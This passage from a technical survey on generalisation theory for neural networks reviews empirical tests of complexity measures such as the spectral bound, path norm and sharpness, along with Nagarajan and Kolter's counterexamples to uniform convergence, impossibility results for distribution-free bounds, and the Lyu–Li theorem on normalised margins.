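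*Distribution of Classification Margins* (2021) describes a similar result for 100 convolutional networks that differed only in the size of their initial weights. The area under the curve of sorted, normalised margins predicted which networks had lower test error. However, the size of the initial weights could have caused the differences in both margins and test error.

### Forty measures and seven training settings

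To separate such causes, the 2019 study by Jiang and colleagues varied seven settings: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. Three values for each setting gave 3⁷ = 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10. Repeated runs and a set of networks trained on SVHN brought the total to more than 10,000. Training stopped at the same loss for every network, since differences in training loss could otherwise predict the generalisation gap.

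"Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them" compared more than 40 measures using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of network pairs that a measure ranks correctly minus the share it ranks wrongly. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for guessing and −1 for a reversed ranking. A second, controlled score compares only networks that differ in a single setting and averages over the seven settings. A measure that ranked networks by depth alone, and ordered those of equal depth at random, would score 0.362 over all pairs but only 0.11 on the controlled score.

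| Measure | All pairs | Controlled score | Pairs differing in depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 | −0.909 |
| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.434 | −0.908 |
| Frobenius distance from initial weights | −0.263 | −0.341 | 0.526 |
| Euclidean norm of all weights | 0.073 | 0.052 | 0.330 |
| 1/γ, with γ the 10th percentile of the margins | 0.124 | 0.121 | 0.758 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.934 |
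| Best sharpness measure | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.824 |

The spectral bound ranked most networks in reverse. Deeper networks in this collection generalised better, but the bound tended to grow with depth. Measuring from zero instead of from the initial weights improved the bound's score but did not make it positive. In the AlexNet experiments of 2017, spectral complexity had distinguished networks trained on true labels from those trained on random labels. It can therefore reflect the difficulty of a task and still fail to predict how changing a training setting affects generalisation.

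The path norm did much better, although a good part of its success came from the depth setting. Its average score over the other six settings was 0.21. The inverse margin had a positive score on average but scored −0.593 for dropout, because stronger dropout reduced both the generalisation gap and the margins.

Sharpness measures, which performed best, describe how far the weights can change before the training error reaches 10 per cent. The version in the table uses the most harmful change, scaled to the size of each weight. Its controlled score was slightly above 0.487, the score from ranking networks by their true gap with random errors of about two percentage points added.

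### Why an average score can mislead

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020) judged each measure by its worst case. A measure that predicts the right direction in nine experiments but always fails in a tenth looks good on average, but a theory that implied this measure would be wrong about the tenth. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and compared pairs of configurations that differed in one respect: learning rate, depth, width, data set or training set size. Ten runs of each configuration gave 100 comparisons per pair. They discarded pairs in which the generalisation gaps were too similar to distinguish from random variation, which left only 328 of the 4,000 pairs that differed in width.

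The study covered 24 measures and about 1.6 million comparisons. Every measure predicted the wrong direction every time for at least one pair of configurations. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, but products of Frobenius norms sometimes grew with training set size in small networks. Norm-based measures predicted the effect of changes in learning rate better than the others. On average, the path norm again did well and spectral measures did poorly.

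Judging a measure by its worst case is a severe test, and Valle-Pérez and Louis argue that the right test depends on what the measure is for. Dziugaite and colleagues themselves expect a useful theory to have a limited scope. In their example, the number of input dimensions explains why support vector machines generalise when there are many more examples than dimensions, but the margin explains it when there are many dimensions. Looking at individual failures shows where one explanation stops working.

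Zhang and Louis found that small changes in training can make norm bounds fail to track test error. They trained ResNet-50, a residual network, on different-sized training sets from FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing images. Changing the optimiser or learning rate barely affected the test error but changed the path norm.

| Optimiser and learning rate | Path norm with small training sets | As the training set grows |
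|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum, 0.01 | about 10⁵ | falls steadily |
| Adam, 0.01 | about 0.1 | does not move in one direction |
| Adam, 0.001 | 10⁵ to 10⁶ | falls by four orders of magnitude |

Dividing by the margin did not remove these differences. With Adam at the higher learning rate, the path norm also kept growing after the network had fitted all the training data. A standard PAC-Bayes measure was less sensitive to the training settings, but it had nearly the same value for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, despite their different test errors.

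Rescaling is again part of the problem. The output of a network with normalisation layers does not depend on the overall size of many of its weights. Zhang and Louis proved that, for networks with this property, training with a fixed learning rate and weight decay gives exactly the same functions as a matched schedule with an exponentially increasing learning rate. The weights can become arbitrarily large under the second schedule, and any measure that depends on their size then grows without a change in test error. Zhang and Louis accept that a good measure should respond to the choice of optimiser, since it can affect generalisation, but only when it changes the learned function.

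Correlation during a single training run is even weaker evidence. *Neural Expansion* (2026) measures how far one can move from a training image in a given direction before the prediction changes. In a network trained on MNIST for ten epochs, the average distance correlated with test accuracy at 0.99. Because both rise during training, many other measures that rise steadily would also correlate highly with test accuracy.

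### Bounds that grow with the training set

A bound on test error should fall as the number of training examples, n, grows, because the error itself falls. Nagarajan and Kolter found that a bound can rise instead. They trained five-layer networks of width 1,024 on MNIST, updating the weights after every example, until 99 per cent of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell as 1/n^0.43, but the distance of the weights from their initial values grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of the spectral norms grew in proportion to n.

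As a result, the spectral and PAC-Bayes bounds of 2017 grew at least as fast as n^0.68, despite the √n in their denominators. With 16 times as many examples, the test error falls by a factor of 3.3 while the bounds rise by a factor of at least 6.6. A larger γ did not prevent this growth. Measuring the weights from a different centre would not help much, because networks that started from the same weights but trained on different samples also moved further apart as n grew. The bounds scaled better with n when each update used a larger batch.

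### An example in which uniform convergence fails

Nagarajan and Kolter then constructed a linear problem to show that the cause can lie in uniform convergence itself. Each input consists of a short signal s and a long noise vector z. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and s = 2yu for a fixed vector u of length 1/√n. The noise has D independent Gaussian coordinates with mean zero and variance 32/D, so the squared length of z is about 32. Training starts with zero weights and adds y·(s, z) for each example, which gives

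signal weights = 2n·u

noise weights = y₁z₁ + … + y_n z_n

Let n = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000. On a new input, the signal contributes 2n × 2 × (1/n) = 4 to the margin. The noise weights are independent of the new noise vector, so they add a random number with mean zero and standard deviation 32√(n/D), or about 1. The classifier errs only when this number is below −4, which happens for about 4 inputs in 100,000.

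The noise weights include each training example's own noise vector, which adds about 32 to that example's margin, for a total of about 36. Replacing z with −z in every training example, while keeping the signals and labels, changes the noise contribution to about −32 and the margin to about −28, so the classifier gets all 1,000 altered examples wrong. Yet the altered sample is exactly as likely as the original, because Gaussian noise is symmetric.

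Suppose a theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 3/4 over the sample, the training and true errors differ by at most ε for every classifier in the class. The original sample and its altered copy each satisfy the guarantee with probability at least 3/4, so both do with probability at least 1/2. When both do, the guarantee applies to the trained classifier on the altered sample, where its error is 1. Its true error is almost zero, so ε must be almost 1.

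The same argument applies to a smaller class containing only the classifiers that the algorithm produces on the samples covered by the guarantee, even though all of them have a tiny true error. The usual margin bound for linear classifiers also fails. The weight vector has length 6√n and the inputs have length about 5.7, so the complexity term is 4 × 6√n × 5.7/(36√n), or about 3.8. This term does not shrink as n grows, because the length of the weight vector grows in proportion to √n.

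A second example uses ordinary training to teach a ReLU network of width 100,000 to separate two classes, which lie on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. The network's error on fresh points fell roughly as 1/√n. But it misclassified every point in a sample made by moving each training point to the other sphere and switching its label, even though that sample was as likely as the original. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that trained deep networks have decision boundaries that are simple overall but have tiny irregularities near the training data. These hardly affect test error, but a uniform guarantee has to account for them.

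### Which bounds escape the argument

Nagarajan and Kolter's argument applies to two-sided guarantees, which also limit how far the training error can exceed the true error. It would not apply to a purely one-sided guarantee, but they know of no easy way to obtain one from the standard tools. PAC-Bayes bounds are usually stated in one direction, but they are also nearly vacuous in these examples. The result does not rule out uniform convergence for training with weight decay, or methods such as algorithmic stability.

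Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, replied that uniform convergence can still do part of the work if one applies it to a substitute classifier. For a trained classifier f and a substitute g, the expected gap of f is the sum of three expected differences:

(true error of f − true error of g) + (true error of g − training error of g) + (training error of g − training error of f)

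Uniform convergence has to control only the middle term. In the example, each input is a string of bits, and its label depends on whether more than half are 1. The learned classifier is right everywhere except on the exact opposites of its training inputs, such as 0110 for 1001. With 40 bits and 1,000 examples, its true error is at most one in a billion. But the opposites of the training inputs, with their correct labels, form an equally likely sample on which the classifier is almost always wrong.

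The substitute classifier comes from redrawing the first k bits of each training input at random. This leaves the true error unchanged on average and raises the training error only slightly. On the sample of opposites, the error drops to about 2^(−k), or one in a million for k = 20. Uniform convergence then works for the substitutes, and the resulting bound on the original classifier's expected gap is 0.7 per cent.

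If one redraws all the bits, the substitute no longer depends on the training data, and the equation only restates the gap of f. Negrea and colleagues also analysed linear regression with more parameters than examples, using as the substitute the solution that training would have found without noise in the labels. This is useful in a proof, but nobody can compute it from real data. The reply therefore supports using uniform convergence as a step in an analysis, but not as a bound that one can evaluate on a trained network.

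*Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* (2022) proposes a different remedy for a similar linear problem. If the signal is strong enough, every classifier whose smallest margin is close to the maximum possible generalises well, but a classifier with half the maximum margin may fail badly. A complexity term proportional to 1/γ cannot reflect such a sharp change, because doubling the margin only halves the term. If the term is at least 1 at half the maximum margin, it is at least 1/2 at the maximum. The paper proves that complexity terms of the form G/γ^p, for a constant G and a whole number p, stay above a fixed constant even for the maximum-margin classifier. A successful bound therefore has to compare a classifier's margin with the maximum possible.

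### Limits for bounds without assumptions on the data

Gastpar and colleagues asked whether any rule that estimates the true error from the training set and the trained classifier can be accurate for all algorithms and all distributions for which some classifier in the class makes no errors. They showed that no rule can if the VC dimension of the class is at least 2n, where n is the number of training examples. Any such estimate must sometimes be off by about 1/8 or more, and this failure affects at least 49 per cent of the combinations of algorithm and distribution they consider.

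A classifier and its training sample may not be enough to estimate test error accurately. Suppose a class shatters 1,000 equally likely points and the sample contains 500 random draws from them. The sample will miss about 61 per cent of the points. A classifier that fits the sample has zero error if its predictions match the true labels of all the missing points, and about 30 per cent error if those labels are random. The classifier and the sample are the same in both cases, so any estimate based only on them is off by at least 15 percentage points in at least one case.

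A rule that also uses knowledge of the training algorithm can do better. For an algorithm that ignores the data and always returns the same classifier, the training error is a good estimate of the test error. But Gastpar and colleagues proved that if an algorithm learns a sufficiently rich set of functions well, no estimate can be accurate for it on every distribution. One example is the set of parity functions, which compute whether chosen input bits contain an odd number of ones. If an algorithm can learn a suitable subset of these functions, any estimate of its error is sometimes off by at least 1/4. Networks with certain architectures can learn such subsets by stochastic gradient descent.

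They think the limit for rules that ignore the algorithm applies to bounds based on spectral, Frobenius and path norms for large networks, though they acknowledge that others may disagree. The theorem allows a margin bound to be valid and small for photographs, but it rules out a bound that is tight for every distribution, so one that is tight for photographs must be loose for some other distribution. They recommend bounds for specific combinations of algorithm and distribution. Nagarajan suggests unlabelled data as one source of information about the distribution, and introduces a precise estimate of test performance that uses such data instead of a complexity measure.

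### Does training find large normalised margins?

Even a tight margin bound would leave open why training finds networks with large normalised margins. The best-known partial answer is a theorem by Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li from 2019. It concerns homogeneous networks, such as ReLU networks without added constants, in which multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^L. Let θ be the list of all weights, ‖θ‖ its Euclidean length, and m₁, …, m_n the training margins in a two-class problem. Suppose training minimises

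E = e^(−m₁) + … + e^(−m_n)

The smallest margin contributes most to this loss. For margins of 10, 12 and 15, ln(1/E) is 9.87, close to the smallest margin. Lyu and Li proved that under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the smoothed normalised margin ln(1/E)/‖θ‖^L never decreases once E is below 1. E can be below 1 only if the network classifies every training example correctly.

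The core of the proof uses the sum V = m₁e^(−m₁) + … + m_n e^(−m_n). Homogeneity implies that ln‖θ‖ grows at the rate LV/‖θ‖². The loss E falls at a rate equal to the squared length of its gradient, which is at least (LV/‖θ‖)². Every margin is at least ln(1/E), so V is at least E·ln(1/E). Together, these facts imply that the logarithm of ln(1/E) grows at a rate of at least L²V/‖θ‖², which is L times the growth rate of ln‖θ‖. The ratio ln(1/E)/‖θ‖^L therefore cannot fall.

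This normalised margin corresponds to the one in the Frobenius-norm bounds. If P is the product of the layers' Frobenius norms and all layers have the same norm, ‖θ‖^L equals L^(L/2)·P. For a fixed depth, maximising the margin relative to ‖θ‖^L is therefore the same as maximising it relative to P. The theorem does not imply that the margin increases relative to spectral complexity or the path norm. *Neural Expansion* uses the result to partly explain why predictions become stable over longer distances from the training images.

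Lyu and Li also showed that any limiting direction of the weights satisfies the first-order conditions for the largest possible margin. Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky proved in 2020 that the direction converges. In 2025, Yuhang Cai, Peter Bartlett and colleagues extended the main results to gradient descent on some approximately homogeneous networks, including some with residual connections, provided the training loss is already small enough.

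A network can satisfy the first-order conditions for maximising the margin without having the largest possible margin. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro showed that for two-layer ReLU networks, the point that training converges to may not even be a local maximum, although it is a global maximum for fully connected networks with linear activations.

Convergence can also be extremely slow. The weights of a homogeneous network grow as (ln t)^(1/L) with training time t. For linear classifiers with logistic loss, Daniel Soudry and colleagues showed that under gradient descent with a fixed step size, the gap to the largest margin shrinks as 1/ln t. Cutting that gap to a tenth requires raising the number of steps to the tenth power, for example from 1,000 to 10³⁰. Convergence is much faster if the step size increases as the loss falls. None of these theorems determines how large the normalised margin will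 be on a real data set.
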